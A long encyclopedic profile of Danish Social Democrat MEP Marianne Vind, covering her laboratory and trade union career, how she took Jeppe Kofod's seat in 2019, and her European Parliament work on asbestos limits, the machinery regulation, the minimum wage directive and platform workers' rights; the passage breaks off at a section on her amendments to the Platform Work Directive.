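# Marianne Vind: trade unionist and Danish Social Democrat in the European Parliament

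## From hospital laboratory to the European Parliament, 1989 to 2019

Marianne Vind, born in Køge in 1970, is a Danish laboratory technician, trade unionist and politician. She has sat in the European Parliament for the Social Democrats since 2 July 2019 and was re-elected in 2024. Her party belongs to the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the Parliament's main centre-left group. Vind is a full member of the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL), which handles EU law on working conditions, workplace safety and social security. The S&D Group's *Marianne VIND* page also lists substitute seats on the Transport and Tourism (TRAN) and Women's Rights and Gender Equality committees, and a place in the delegation for relations with the Korean Peninsula.

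The Parliament shares lawmaking with the Council, where the national governments sit. Vind has worked mostly on legislation about people's working lives, covering asbestos, stress, drivers' rest breaks, and the position of couriers and drivers who get their jobs and instructions from an app. Before entering the Parliament, she had worked in laboratories for some eighteen years, counting her traineeship, and had held union office for almost as long.

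### Laboratory work and union office

Vind left upper secondary school in Kalundborg, an industrial port in western Zealand, in 1989. The first jobs listed in the CV on *Marianne VIND*, a page on Parltrack, which republishes the Parliament's data, are from that year. Vind was a cafeteria assistant on the ferry *Peder Paars* and a temporary clinical assistant in Kalundborg, then worked in cleaning and as a laboratory assistant in 1991 and 1992. Vind began training for a trade in 1993, as a hospital laboratory trainee in the pathology department of Rigshospitalet, the national hospital in Copenhagen.

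Vind first held a union post as a trainee, representing the trainees in dbio, the association of hospital laboratory technicians, in 1994 and 1995. Vind then worked at Molde Hospital in Norway from 1996 to 1998 (the Norwegian title for the job is bioengineer) and returned to Rigshospitalet for a year. In 1999 Vind left hospitals for industry, working first at BioImage, a biotechnology company. In 2000 Vind moved to Novozymes, a maker of industrial enzymes, in Kalundborg, and stayed for eleven years.

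In 2002 Vind became union representative for the laboratory technicians at Novozymes. Union members at a Danish workplace elect a representative from among themselves to check that the company keeps to the collective agreement, negotiate local terms under it, and speak for colleagues in disputes. When local talks fail, the union can take the case to arbitration. Long after Vind's time, the union HK Privat represented the technicians' club at Novozymes against the company in *faglig voldgift 2022-829*, an arbitration case published by the Danish Labour Court (Arbejdsretten).

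From 2006 to 2011 Vind also chaired the Danish Association of Laboratory Technicians (Dansk Laborant-Forening), a professional association inside the larger union HK. Its members do more than bench work, and Dansk Laborant-Forening/HK's brochure *Meet 9 specialists who are creating the future* portrays analysts, trainers and quality auditors among others. The chair of such a body deals with professional matters such as training as well as pay. The association appoints a member to the committee on the technicians' course at a Copenhagen college, as the member list in Erhvervsakademi København's *Uddannelsesudvalget for Laborant* shows. *EBA i laboratorier* (2010), guidance on repetitive strain from Vind's time as chair, warned that monotonous laboratory work could lead to sick leave, osteoarthritis, stress and, at worst, exclusion from the labour market.

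In 2011 Vind left the laboratory to become vice-chair of HK Privat, and she held that post until 2019. According to an arbitration ruling in a 2009 case, published by Arbejdsretten, HK had some 320,000 members at about that time, in four sectors (shops, private companies, local government and the state) that each negotiated their own collective agreements. HK Privat, the sector for private companies, organises office, IT and laboratory staff. Its vice-chair deputises for the sector chair and speaks for the sector in public, but is not part of the union's daily national leadership, which consists of the four sector chairs and two federation officers. From 2014 to 2016 Vind also took a master's degree in professional communication at Roskilde University.

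Vind's arguments from those years are recorded in twelve proposals on the working environment that HK submitted to the employment committee of the Folketing, the Danish parliament, in the 2017–18 session. She is the named spokesperson on three of them.

One called for compulsory training in the psychosocial working environment for every manager with staff. Vind argued that managers now had to know what makes employees thrive, as well as the workflows and production targets. HK cited a survey of 1,269 of its members in which 44% had changed jobs because of bad management, and a hospital study of 38 workplaces in which 87% of the people on stress leave blamed poor management to a moderate or high degree. Both figures rest on employees' opinions of their bosses, so they are better evidence of a widespread grievance than of what makes people ill.

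Vind also proposed a special workplace risk assessment for employees over 55. She reasoned that because politicians kept raising the pension age, employers should review older employees' conditions as they already did for pregnant staff. Her last proposal was to give a fixed number of hours to safety representatives, the employees whom colleagues choose to look after health and safety. The law gave them the "necessary" time without saying how much that was, and 34% of HK's representatives in one survey did not have enough. Vind argued that prevention does more for health than waiting until people fall ill.

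### The Danish model and EU labour law

Danish unions have a reputation for keeping legislators out of working life, so it may seem odd that a Danish union officer went to parliament for new rules. The reputation is accurate on pay, and Denmark has no statutory minimum wage. Under what Danes call the Danish model, unions and employers set pay and many working conditions by collective agreement, renegotiate every few years, and settle disputes through arbitration and a labour court.

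The agreements cover much more than wages. The 33 protocols that Dansk Industri (2023), the main employers' organisation in industry, signed with HK Privat in March 2023 deal with pension rates, parental leave, the role of workplace representatives and the working hours of shop staff, among other things. Members vote on the agreements and do not always support them. *Stemmeprocenter*, a tally by FAOS, a labour-market research centre at the University of Copenhagen, shows that in 2010, the year before Vind became vice-chair, only 12.1% of the HK Privat members who voted said yes, on a turnout of 46%. In the metalworkers' union, Dansk Metal, 83.2% of those who voted said yes.

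Health and safety is different because the Working Environment Act governs it. Since 2010 the law had let each workplace negotiate its number of safety representatives, with the employer deciding if the two sides could not agree. HK reported that its area had since lost about 1,000 of its 4,600 representatives, and it asked for fixed limits again instead of negotiation. Another HK officer, not Vind, made that case. So the model relied on agreements above all for pay, and on law where the unions judged that bargaining left people exposed.

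EU labour law fits awkwardly into this system. A directive has to cover every worker within its scope, including those in firms without a collective agreement, so the Danish state must usually fill the gaps with legislation. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes the final decision on what a right in EU law means, whatever Danish unions and employers intended. There is also a fear that workers may see less reason to pay union dues if the EU sets a wage floor, and that unions with fewer members will negotiate worse agreements.

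The Court had given unions a concrete reason to worry in the 2007 *Laval* case, when it ruled against Swedish unions that had blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company sign a collective agreement. It found that the blockade unjustifiably restricted the company's freedom to provide services across borders. The ruling put the right to take industrial action below a market freedom, and Sweden's bargaining system resembles Denmark's. A motion from the 2017–18 session in Folketingstidende, the Folketing's official record, describes the European Trade Union Confederation's proposal for a "social protocol" that would give union and social rights precedence whenever they conflict with economic freedoms. According to the motion, the protocol was not an attempt to give the EU more power.

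None of this made the Danish labour movement hostile to the EU. The union confederation LO opened its submission ahead of the 2019 election, *Høringssvar vedr. input til næste Europa-Parlament og -Kommission* (2018), by crediting European cooperation with helping bring peace and security to much of the continent. In its election programme, Socialdemokratiet called for higher climate targets and a stronger EU to fight multinational tax avoidance, which it estimated cost Denmark at least 5 billion kroner a year in revenue. Unions also wanted tighter European rules against social dumping, where foreign firms undercut local pay and conditions, because no Danish agreement can change the rules of the single market. A Danish Social Democrat working on employment law in Brussels therefore has to judge whether each proposal protects workers or takes over something their unions would rather negotiate.

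### How Vind won the seat

Accounts of the 2019 election differ. Some have Vind "elected" that year; others have Vind "replacing" Jeppe Kofod. The official papers settle the matter.

Denmark voted on 26 May 2019. Parties could rank their candidates in a fixed order or run them side by side, in which case personal votes decided who was elected. The Social Democrats ran nine candidates side by side. Danmarks Statistik's *Opgørelse af Europa-Parlamentsvalget den 26. maj 2019* (2019), the official count, records 592,645 votes and three seats for the party. The seats went to Kofod, with 188,757 personal votes, Christel Schaldemose, with 65,179, and Niels Fuglsang, with 29,444. Vind came fourth with 27,396 votes, 2,048 fewer than Fuglsang, and became first substitute.

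Denmark also held a general election on 5 June, which put the Social Democratic leader Mette Frederiksen in power. She brought Kofod home from the European Parliament, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Foreign minister Jeppe Kofod fails to make parliament* (2022). He became foreign minister on 27 June, according to Humanity in Action's *Jeppe Kofod* (2020). Two days earlier, the Folketing had dealt with the validity of the European election, an item on the agenda in Folketingstidende's *3. møde* (2019). EU electoral law bars national ministers from sitting in the Parliament, so his seat passed to the first substitute.

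Vind's mandate runs from 2 July, when the new Parliament met. The Danish formalities took longer. Folketinget's *Dagsorden* (2019), an agenda for a committee meeting on 28 August, lists the approval of Vind as Kofod's replacement, backdated to 2 July, as its first item.

It is therefore accurate to say that Vind "replaced Kofod", although Vind served the whole term and Kofod none of it. The other version probably comes from pages such as *The Danish members of the European Parliament are*, where Økonomi- og Indenrigsministeriet, the ministry responsible for elections, lists Vind among the members alongside the 2019 results. Three candidates from other parties won seats outright with fewer personal votes than Vind, among them Karen Melchior of the Social Liberals with 17,292. Vind did not win a seat outright because the Social Democrats won three seats and had three more popular candidates.

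### Files, roles and first posts

A member's influence depends largely on the committees. When the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament refers it to the committee responsible for the subject, where the political groups divide the work. One member becomes rapporteur, drafts the committee's text and seeks a majority for it. Each of the other groups names a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates compromises for the group. After the committee has voted, and unless the full Parliament objects, the rapporteur leads the talks with the Council, and the shadow rapporteurs take part. The full Parliament then votes on the outcome.

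Other committees with an interest can send a committee opinion, a set of suggested changes with its own author, which the responsible committee may take up or ignore. The Parliament also adopts own-initiative reports, which are not responses to legislative proposals and are not binding, though they can push the Commission towards proposing legislation.

A rapporteur usually has more say than a shadow rapporteur, and a shadow more than someone who writes an opinion, but the kind of file matters as much as the title. A shadow who changes one number in a directive may affect more workplaces than a rapporteur whose resolution the Commission shelves. In Parltrack's list for the first term, Vind was EMPL's lead on one own-initiative report and two resolutions, none of which could become law. On proposals for binding law, Vind worked as a shadow or wrote an opinion.

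Amendments call for more caution, because a signature shows that Vind supported the text but seldom shows who wrote it. Her name is on some 1,927 amendments. S&D members often sign in blocks, and 933 of the amendments she signed also carry the name of one Spanish colleague, Estrella Durá Ferrandis.

Vind became a substitute on TRAN on 5 September 2019 and a full member of EMPL on 16 September, and held both posts until the term ended in July 2024. The two posts carried different rights, though short biographies sometimes list them as equal memberships. A substitute may attend, speak and take on files, as Vind did with TRAN's opinion on platform workers, but votes only when a full member of the same group is away. From September 2020 to March 2022 Vind was also a substitute on the special committee on beating cancer.

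Vind spent three days in September 2019 on Parliament's delegation for the Korean Peninsula, then moved to the delegation for Southeast Asia and the regional association ASEAN, where she was vice-chair from 9 October 2019 to the end of the term. Her first written question to the Commission came on 28 October. Parltrack's *58 Written questions of Marianne VIND* gives its subject as work-related cancer in the EU. Her next, in December, was about posted workers whose employer goes bankrupt.

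## Workplace safety, pay and social security files, 2019 to 2024

Vind was rapporteur for only one full report before 2024, a non-binding own-initiative report that was the Parliament's response to the European Commission's *EU strategic framework on health and safety at work 2021-2027* (2021). The framework is built around "vision zero", the aim of ending deaths caused by work. Work-related cancer, the subject of Vind's first written question, is also a main topic of the report.

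### The health and safety report

Vind published a draft in October 2021. It repeated many of the Parliament's existing positions and called for more legislation, according to *Marianne Vind wants to strengthen OSH strategy on occupational safety and health*, by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. After other members amended the draft, the employment committee adopted the final text, the European Parliament's *A new EU strategic framework on health and safety at work* (2022), by 43 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Every member present from the centre-right, liberal, green and left groups voted for it, and all the votes against came from the two groups furthest to the right. The full Parliament passed it in March 2022 by 551 votes to 30, with 110 abstentions, according to a Parliament summary with the same title.

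The resolution is therefore a majority text, and much of it may have come from others. Its explanatory statement reflects Vind's own views more closely, because the rapporteur is responsible for it and members do not vote on it. In it, Vind argued that vision zero should cover injuries and the slow wearing down of body and mind, as well as deaths.

Members wanted binding exposure limits for at least 25 more harmful substances by the end of 2022. Cancer accounts for 52% of work-related deaths in the EU, according to the report. Members also asked for a directive on psychosocial risks that would address causes of stress such as poor management and badly designed jobs, instead of leaving each employee to cope. They wanted managers to complete training in preventing such risks before taking up their duties. Vind had made a similar request to the Folketing on HK's behalf a few years earlier. Some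 of the supporting evidence is thin. For example, the claim that stress causes over half of all lost working days comes from a 2009 publication.

The Commission had planned to deal with repetitive strain by reviewing two older directives, on workplaces and on screen work. Members asked for a broader law on muscle and joint disorders, covering heavy lifting, repetitive movements, vibration, and long periods of standing or sitting.

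One paragraph, on artificial intelligence, calls on the Commission to consider a law clarifying who is responsible for health and safety when an employer uses AI systems. It also calls for safeguards against harm from algorithmic management (the use of automated systems to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers) and for human oversight of algorithmic decisions, which workers should be able to contest and, where relevant, have reversed. Vind's explanatory statement mentions digital platforms and new technologies but not algorithms, so the paragraph is better evidence of the committee's views than of her own priorities at the time.

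The Commission mostly did what it had already promised, proposing new limits for asbestos in September 2022 and for lead in February 2023. The resolution had welcomed both commitments. The 2024 lead law set the air limit at 30 micrograms per cubic metre, although the EU chemicals agency's scientific committee had recommended 4. It kept the committee's recommended blood limit of 150 micrograms per litre, despite members' objection that this did not properly protect women, above all pregnant women.

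The demands that went beyond the Commission's plans were less successful. The 25 substances did not get limits by the end of 2022, and the Commission proposed no directive on psychosocial risks or muscle and joint disorders before the term ended. It issued a non-binding communication on mental health in 2023. The resolution also repeated the Parliament's 2021 request for a right to disconnect from work outside working hours. Parltrack's *34 Plenary speeches of Marianne VIND* includes one from a debate titled "Parliament's call for the right to disconnect - three years on".

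### Asbestos

Asbestos was the file where Vind could negotiate a binding exposure limit. The EU banned asbestos in 2005, but it remains in schools, housing and water pipes, and renovation releases its fibres. The health and safety report attributed around 88,000 deaths a year in Europe to it. Véronique Trillet-Lenoir, a French liberal, was the rapporteur for the new directive, and Parltrack lists Vind as one of six shadow rapporteurs.

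The dispute was over how many fibres a cubic metre of workplace air may contain, averaged over an eight-hour day.

| Stage | Limit, fibres per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Directive of 2009 | 100,000 |
| Parliament's resolution, October 2021 | 1,000 |
| Commission's proposal, September 2022 | 10,000 |
| Committee's position, April 2023 | 1,000 |
| Final law, 2023 | 10,000 counting the thinnest fibres, or 2,000 without them |

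The governments in the Council accepted the Commission's asbestos limit in December 2022 and wanted seven years to introduce a new way of counting fibres, according to Paulic's interview *Asbestos, "focusing only on exposure limit value is not enough"*. The title states Trillet-Lenoir's argument. Optical microscopes miss the thinnest fibres, so a strict limit is less useful if laboratories cannot detect those fibres.

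Other members welcomed better detection but also wanted the strict limit. In February 2023 some called for a return to the Parliament's 2021 figure, according to Agence Europe's *Occupational exposure to asbestos, certain elected representatives calling for return to 2021*. On 1 March the shadow rapporteurs still disagreed with Trillet-Lenoir over the figure, as Agence Europe's *Occupational exposure to asbestos, choice of limit value and calculation methods* reported. They largely got their way in the committee, which backed 1,000 fibres on 26 April by 40 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Asbestos, Véronique Trillet-Lenoir obtains a strong mandate from European Parliament committee*.

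Vind deserves some of the credit for that, though it is hard to say how much. The Social Democrats had campaigned for the figure, as the S&D Group's *Only asbestos-free work is safe work* shows. But Nikolaj Villumsen, a Dane in the Left group, had been rapporteur for the 2021 resolution that set it, and was now also a shadow rapporteur.

The Council did not accept a limit of 1,000 fibres. Under the compromise described in the S&D Group's *European Parliament the driving force for protection of workers against asbestos*, each country chooses between two kinds of electron microscope. The limit is 10,000 fibres if the microscope detects thin fibres and 2,000 if it detects only thicker ones. Countries have six years to introduce some of the measures. Compared with the Council's opening position, the Parliament had gained a year and the lower limit for countries that don't count thin fibres. Vind,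 the group's negotiator, called the Commission's proposal an improvement on existing law but said that no level of exposure is safe. The Parliament adopted the directive in October 2023 by 614 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Exposure to asbestos*.

A worker might spend two hours ripping out old insulation board, in air containing 30,000 fibres per cubic metre, and the other six hours of the shift in clean air. The average exposure is then 30,000 × 2 ÷ 8, or 7,500 fibres per cubic metre. That is legal under both the old limit and the new one, but seven and a half times the limit the Parliament had asked for. If the job takes four hours, the average rises to 15,000, which is well within the old limit but above the new one. The employer must then stop the work and find and deal with the cause before work resumes. A person doing moderate physical work breathes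 roughly 10 cubic metres of air in a shift, so the new limit cuts the most a worker may legally inhale in a day from about a million fibres to about 100,000.

Whether air meets the limit can depend on the choice of microscope. The two limits are equally strict only when thin fibres make up four-fifths of the total. At that share, the two-hour job would involve 1,500 thicker fibres, under the limit of 2,000. If only half the fibres were thin, there would be 3,750 thicker ones, and the air would fail in a country that had chosen the second method.

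Employers also have new duties that do not depend on a measurement. The European Parliament's *Deal on better protecting EU workers from the risks of asbestos* lists protective and breathing equipment, safe cleaning of work clothes, a decontamination procedure and better training. These may matter more than the limit to someone on a small renovation job where nobody samples the air. In *European Parliament adopts new Asbestos directive*, BWI, the building workers' international federation, called the outcome a great victory for construction workers and noted that governments had two years to lower the limit.

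### Machines that learn

Vind had a smaller role in the machinery regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines from saws to industrial robots. She wrote the employment committee's opinion, but the internal market committee was in charge, and the Slovak conservative Ivan Štefanec led its work on the file.

Part of the dispute was about who checks a machine before it goes on sale. Manufacturers may check most machines themselves, but the law can require an independent testing body to check the riskiest. Machine learning makes this choice harder. Suppose a camera system stops a robot arm whenever a hand comes too close. If the system learned to recognise hands from examples, and its behaviour can change, a test on the day of sale may not show how it will act a year later. The European Trade Union Confederation argued for outside certification of machinery using AI in its *position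 paper on the EC proposal for a regulation on machinery products* (2022). Štefanec wanted manufacturers to keep the option of checking potentially high-risk machines themselves, arguing that this mattered for competitiveness and especially for smaller firms.

The employment committee's opinion of March 2022, which the European Parliament printed with the lead committee's report, opens with changes that would apply to all machines, including those that learn. It proposes that workers and their representatives take part in risk assessment, including when a machine is installed and operated, and that instructions be available in all relevant languages. The Commission had proposed lower inspection fees for small firms, and the opinion added that the safety requirements themselves should apply equally to all companies.

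Elżbieta Rafalska, a Polish conservative who opposed Vind on other files, proposed more specific wording on learning systems. She wanted a new entry in the high-risk list for safety components with "fully or partially evolving behaviour or logic", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Elżbieta RAFALSKA related to 2021/0105(COD)*. The Council produced a similar definition tied to machine learning. The unions asked negotiators in ETUC's *Letter to Deputy Permanent Representatives* (2022) to use the Council's version because it was more precise.

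That version became law. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in, need an independent check before sale. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limits, its data and how it was tested. The unions got the outside check they wanted, but the decisive wording came from the Council, not Vind.

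Some traces of the opinion appear in what followed. Taylor Wessing (2022), a law firm that produced a marked-up copy of the proposal, noted that the internal market committee had based its position partly on the employment committee's changes. The European Parliament's *Machinery products* (2022) lists a compromise that replaced the opinion's first two amendments, on vision zero and worker participation, with wording backed by six political groups. The opinion had proposed singling out "workers and users" for protection. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the final text, which passed by 595 votes to 7 with 30 abstentions, refers instead to "consumers and professional users". As adopted, the regulation was to apply from January 2027.

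### Coach drivers, mobile workers and the working poor

Vind's last opinion of the term concerned coach drivers. EU rules require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, and in 2023 the Commission proposed letting drivers on tours and charter trips divide their breaks and rest periods more freely. This suits sightseeing timetables, but employers could use the flexibility to fit more work into the day. Parltrack's *3 Opinions of Marianne VIND* includes the text the employment committee sent to the transport committee. The health and safety report had already included a request for governments to enforce rest rules and ensure that employers' schedules did not overload drivers. The law adopted in 2024 kept the 45-minute total but allowed coach drivers to split it into breaks of at least 15 minutes each, in any order. On some longer tours they may also postpone a daily rest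 by an hour.

The digital social security pass was meant to let inspectors verify a worker's cover on the spot. When a company sends a Polish bricklayer to a site in Denmark, the worker usually stays insured in Poland, so a Danish inspector who suspects that nobody is paying the contributions has to check with the Polish authorities. Vind led the committee's work on a November 2021 resolution asking the Commission for a legislative proposal. The health and safety report repeated the request and extended it to non-EU nationals covered by EU mobility rules. The Commission made no proposal before the term ended.

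Vind was shadow rapporteur for the report on in-work poverty led by Özlem Demirel of the German Left. The report covered people who have a job but live in a household below the poverty line. The subject was awkward for a Danish Social Democrat because the most obvious remedy at EU level was a minimum wage law, which the Commission had proposed in October 2020.

### The minimum wage directive

The proposal put Vind's loyalties in conflict, because Social Democrats across Europe wanted it while Danish unions and employers wanted the EU to stay out of pay bargaining. The first entry in Parltrack's *51 Amendments of Marianne VIND related to 2020/0310(COD)* is a call for the Parliament to reject the proposal outright.

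The other fifty amendments would have changed the proposed directive. One would have altered its title from a directive "on adequate minimum wages" to one on a framework for promoting them. Another would have rewritten a passage to stress that in some countries workers' protection comes only from collective agreements. A member who wants a proposal rejected but expects to lose that vote still has reason to seek changes that make it less objectionable. Vind's signature on the amendments shows opposition to the directive as proposed, whoever drafted them.

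The Parliament adopted the directive in September 2022 by 505 votes to 92, with 44 abstentions (European Parliament, *Adequate minimum wages in the European Union*, 2022). These totals do not show how Vind voted, so the amendments are firmer evidence of her position.

Supporters of the minimum wage directive had a strong case. Inflation was eating into low wages, and Agnes Jongerius, the Dutch Social Democrat who was one of the two rapporteurs, argued that people were struggling to make ends meet and that work had to pay again. Quoted in the European Parliament's *Parliament adopts new rules on adequate minimum wages for all workers* (2022), she also said the law would boost collective bargaining. The directive requires governments to draw up an action plan if collective agreements cover fewer than 80% of employees. *ETUC welcomes minimum wage vote but warns of growing pay crisis*, from EPSU,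 the European public service unions, counts this among the law's important gains. The directive also does not oblige a country without a statutory minimum wage to introduce one.

That last safeguard answers the simplest Danish objection, but it doesn't settle who decides on pay. The EU treaties exclude pay from the Union's powers over social policy. The European Parliament and Council's *Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets direktiv om passende mindstelønninger i Den Europæiske Union* (2022) relies on the power to regulate working conditions, and a government that accepted this reasoning might find it harder to resist the next proposal. The risk was probably worth taking for low-paid workers in countries with weak unions, but Danish workers with good collective agreements had less to gain.

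In 2023 Denmark asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive. In November 2025 the Court upheld most of it but annulled the criteria for setting statutory minimum wages and a rule against cutting them through automatic indexation.

Although Vind and Jongerius disagreed over minimum wages, Parltrack lists both names on 852 amendments. Because so many were co-signed, amendment totals are a poor measure of Vind's own influence. The file with the most amendments, 127, is a law on cleaner fuels for ships, on which Vind was neither rapporteur nor shadow rapporteur. There is only one for the machinery regulation, on which Vind wrote a committee's entire opinion.

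## Platform workers and the algorithms that direct them, 2020 to 2024

Vind wanted the EU to stay out of wage-setting, but she repeatedly asked it to intervene on platform work, which is paid work that a company organises through an app or website, such as food delivery or ride-hailing. The two positions are more consistent than they seem, because Danish unions bargain mainly for employees, and a courier whom the company treats as self-employed is usually outside the collective bargaining system.

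### How an app manages people

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software offers the delivery to a courier for a fee, usually someone nearby who is logged in. The courier has a short time to accept. The platform tracks the courier's position by phone during the delivery, and the customer may leave a rating afterwards. The software can combine ratings, delivery times and refused jobs to determine who gets the next offers or a bonus. If a courier's record is poor enough, or looks like fraud, the platform may close their account.

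In an ordinary delivery firm, a dispatcher or supervisor would do most of this. The introduction to the EU's law on platform work, the European Parliament and Council's *Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets direktiv om forbedring af arbejdsvilkårene for platformsarbejde* (2024), lists tasks that automated systems increasingly take over from managers, including setting hours, giving instructions and penalising people. Workers often don't know what data the system uses or how their behaviour affects its decisions, and they may have nobody to ask.

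An app's control over drivers matters for their employment status because courts look at how people actually work, whatever the contract calls them. A driver whose app sets the price and penalises refusals has little of the freedom that comes with running a business, even though platforms often describe themselves as intermediaries between customers and independent drivers. On 13 September 2021 a Dutch court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told the Parliament that evening that the judge had described being subject to an algorithm as a modern form of employer control. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), she said there had been more than 100 court cases across the EU and that workers had won most of them.

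A wrongly classified worker can lose sick pay, holiday pay and protection against dismissal. Companies that employ their drivers properly also have to compete with those that avoid these costs. But some apps really are intermediaries. Leila Chaibi of the French Left gave the example of Doctolib, a service for booking medical appointments.

### The first amendments

Vind's name was on amendments about platforms' algorithms from May 2020, when TRAN was preparing its contribution to the Parliament's recommendations for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the responsibilities of online services. Most of the amendments in Parltrack's *21 Amendments of Marianne VIND related to 2020/2018(INL)* (2020) concern competition, data sharing and consumers. But one amended a request for a European platform authority, adding a sentence about overseeing algorithms to prevent discrimination, misinformation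 and the exploitation of workers. Another cited an International Labour Organisation call for international rules on data and algorithmic accountability at work.

That second passage reappeared nine months later, almost word for word and with the same misprint ("Fundament Rights"), among the amendments to an opinion that Vind was drafting, so the wording may not have been her own.

### The transport committee's opinion

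The opinion was TRAN's contribution to an own-initiative report on platform workers, which Sylvie Brunet, a French liberal, was preparing for EMPL. According to Parltrack, members tabled 141 amendments to Vind's draft. Many quote the passage they would change, so much of what Vind proposed can be read there. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Benoît LUTGEN related to 2019/2186(INI)* (2021) contains the draft wording on working conditions, and its *7 Amendments of Anne-Sophie PELLETIER related to 2019/2186(INI)* (2021) contains a remark about a third category of worker, between employee and self-employed. The final version is the European Parliament's *Rimelige arbejdsvilkår, rettigheder og social beskyttelse for platformsarbejdstagere* (2021).

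| Subject | Vind's draft | Adopted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | A strategy to align them with those of regular employees | A strategy for good conditions, aligned where necessary with those of employees or the self-employed, and respecting platforms' flexibility |
| Employment status | Help governments determine it; scepticism about a third category | Help governments determine it in a way that leaves room for new business models, with fair competition and decent conditions; no mention of a third category |
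| Algorithms | Transparency and non-discrimination in service, task allocation, pricing, ranking and advertising | The same, plus rating and reward systems and data security |
| Workers' data | Portability between platforms | Access, portability and compatibility between platforms, with full use of national powers to protect employees' data |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate paragraph | Human control of management decisions and a right to appeal |

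The committee weakened Vind's text on employment status and strengthened the parts on algorithms. Paragraph 6, on transparency, is closest to Vind's draft. Paragraph 7 welcomes AI as part of the platforms' business, then calls for its use to protect workers' health, safety, privacy and conditions. Others deserve much of the credit for that paragraph, including Tilly Metz, a Green from Luxembourg, who proposed human oversight of automated decisions in Parltrack's *22 Amendments of Tilly METZ related to 2019/2186(INI)* (2021).

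Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, wanted audits of the algorithms and explanations of how platforms set pay and allocate jobs, according to Parltrack's *18 Amendments of Kathleen VAN BREMPT related to 2019/2186(INI)* (2021). The committee asked the Commission to consider letting an existing EU agency supervise AI on transport and tourism platforms, but did not ask for audits.

In the final text, members also asked the Commission to revise competition rules so that platform workers could bargain collectively, or have an equivalent form of dialogue, in line with national practice. Competition law is an obstacle because it can treat self-employed people who agree on a minimum price as businesses fixing prices.

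TRAN adopted the opinion on 15 April 2021 by 39 votes to 9. Five Greens, three members of the Left and one member without a group voted against it. Metz was among the Greens who opposed it, despite the paragraph on human control. Vind, voting as a substitute, was in the majority, which ranged from the Social Democrats to the far-right Identity and Democracy group.

The balance of votes on the committee helps explain the compromise. The Social Democrats had 10 of the 48 votes cast. With the Greens, the Left and Mario Furore of Italy's Five Star Movement, they would have had 19, six short of a majority. A stronger text could therefore have passed, but only with the support of at least six of the seven liberals on the committee.

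In *European Parliament TRAN Committee opinion fails to take a stance*, the European Transport Workers' Federation welcomed the passages on collective bargaining and on platforms' duty to obey the law. Its main complaint was that the committee had not asked for a presumption of employment, which would treat a platform worker as an employee unless the platform proved otherwise. It also objected that the committee's request for room for new business models left open a third status with only some labour rights. Its smaller objections were that the committee referred to "several" rulings on misclassification when Spain alone had 41, and praised job creation without mentioning that a surplus of riders was pushing down their fees.

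The criticism was fair, but the committee was only partly to blame. Vind had not asked for a presumption in her draft paragraph on employment status either. The committee did not adopt an amendment that recommended a Californian law as a model for such a rule. It was also responsible for the missing warning about a third category. Vind may have been cautious about the presumption because an EU rule on who counts as an employee would also bind Denmark.

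### "Employee light"

Vind was more direct in the plenary debate on Brunet's report, on the day of the Dutch ruling. Vind said platforms such as Uber, Wolt and Deliveroo had brought innovation, but also insecure conditions from the past. Drivers and couriers, Vind said, were working without insurance or safety equipment, and people on unpredictable zero-hours contracts couldn't plan their lives or finances. Vind argued that platforms now wanted a third category of worker that would let them keep avoiding an employer's responsibilities. Vind called this "lønmodtager light", or "employee light", and said it would be poison for Europe's social labour market model.

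Rogal (2021) quoted the phrase prominently in *Platform workers, such as Uber drivers are employees not self-employed say MEPs*, but listed Vind as Swedish. Vind was speaking for TRAN, but the committee's opinion did not condemn a third category, so the speech is better evidence of her own position than of the committee's. It also matches what is known of the original draft.

Vind did not mention algorithms in the speech, but other speakers did. Brunet wanted platforms to explain how their systems allocate jobs, set prices and deactivate accounts. Nicolas Schmit, the commissioner for jobs, said it was unacceptable for people to lose their work simply because of how someone had programmed an algorithm. Van Sparrentak wanted humans to make all important staffing decisions.

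Three days later the Parliament adopted the resolution by 524 votes to 39, with 124 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Fair working conditions, rights and social protection for platform workers* (2021) records that members asked the Commission to propose the presumption missing from TRAN's opinion. The Commission had already promised a proposal for that December. Members also made the demands on algorithmic decisions that Vind repeated in her health and safety report the following year.

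### Flexibility and its price

Uber's best-known objection was that employment would take away drivers' freedom. In May 2021, the company called compulsory employment a "giant tradeoff" that would remove virtually all the flexibility that had attracted many people to app work (Euronews, 2021). There is evidence that platform workers do have this freedom. A later TRAN opinion, the European Parliament's *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets direktiv om forbedring af arbejdsvilkårene for platformsarbejde* (2022), cites a study of selected platforms in which agreed working hours accounted for only about 3% of pay and no platform had an exclusivity clause. Most platform workers also have another job or source of income.

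Supporters of the presumption answered that it would not affect genuinely self-employed people, a point the European Trade Union Confederation made in *MEPs vote to end false self-employment by platforms* (2021). Anne-Sophie Pelletier, a French member of the Left, replied in one of her amendments to Vind's draft that workers can decide when to log on but cannot choose their customers or the terms on which they serve them.

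Pelletier's distinction is persuasive. Choosing when to work is a real benefit, but it doesn't make someone independent if the platform controls the rest of the job. Employment doesn't require fixed hours, either. Uber still had a point about the practical effects. A company that has to pay employees while they wait for orders has a reason to limit how many can log on, so some people who like the present arrangement would probably be worse off after the change.

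The Polish conservative Elżbieta Rafalska raised a different objection in the September debate. She said a presumption would treat self-employed people on platforms differently from other self-employed people, and she thought employment law should remain national. Van Sparrentak answered that individual workers were suing companies with far more money and lawyers. A platform may use nearly identical contracts for thousands of people, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company. This does not fully answer Rafalska's objection, because a freelancer who depends on one client outside the platforms may be just as weak and gets no such help.

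### Vind's nine amendments to the directive

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021. Gualmini, an Italian Social Democrat who had been her group's shadow rapporteur on the earlier resolution, became EMPL's lead rapporteur and negotiated for the Parliament. Vind worked on the proposal as an ordinary committee member.

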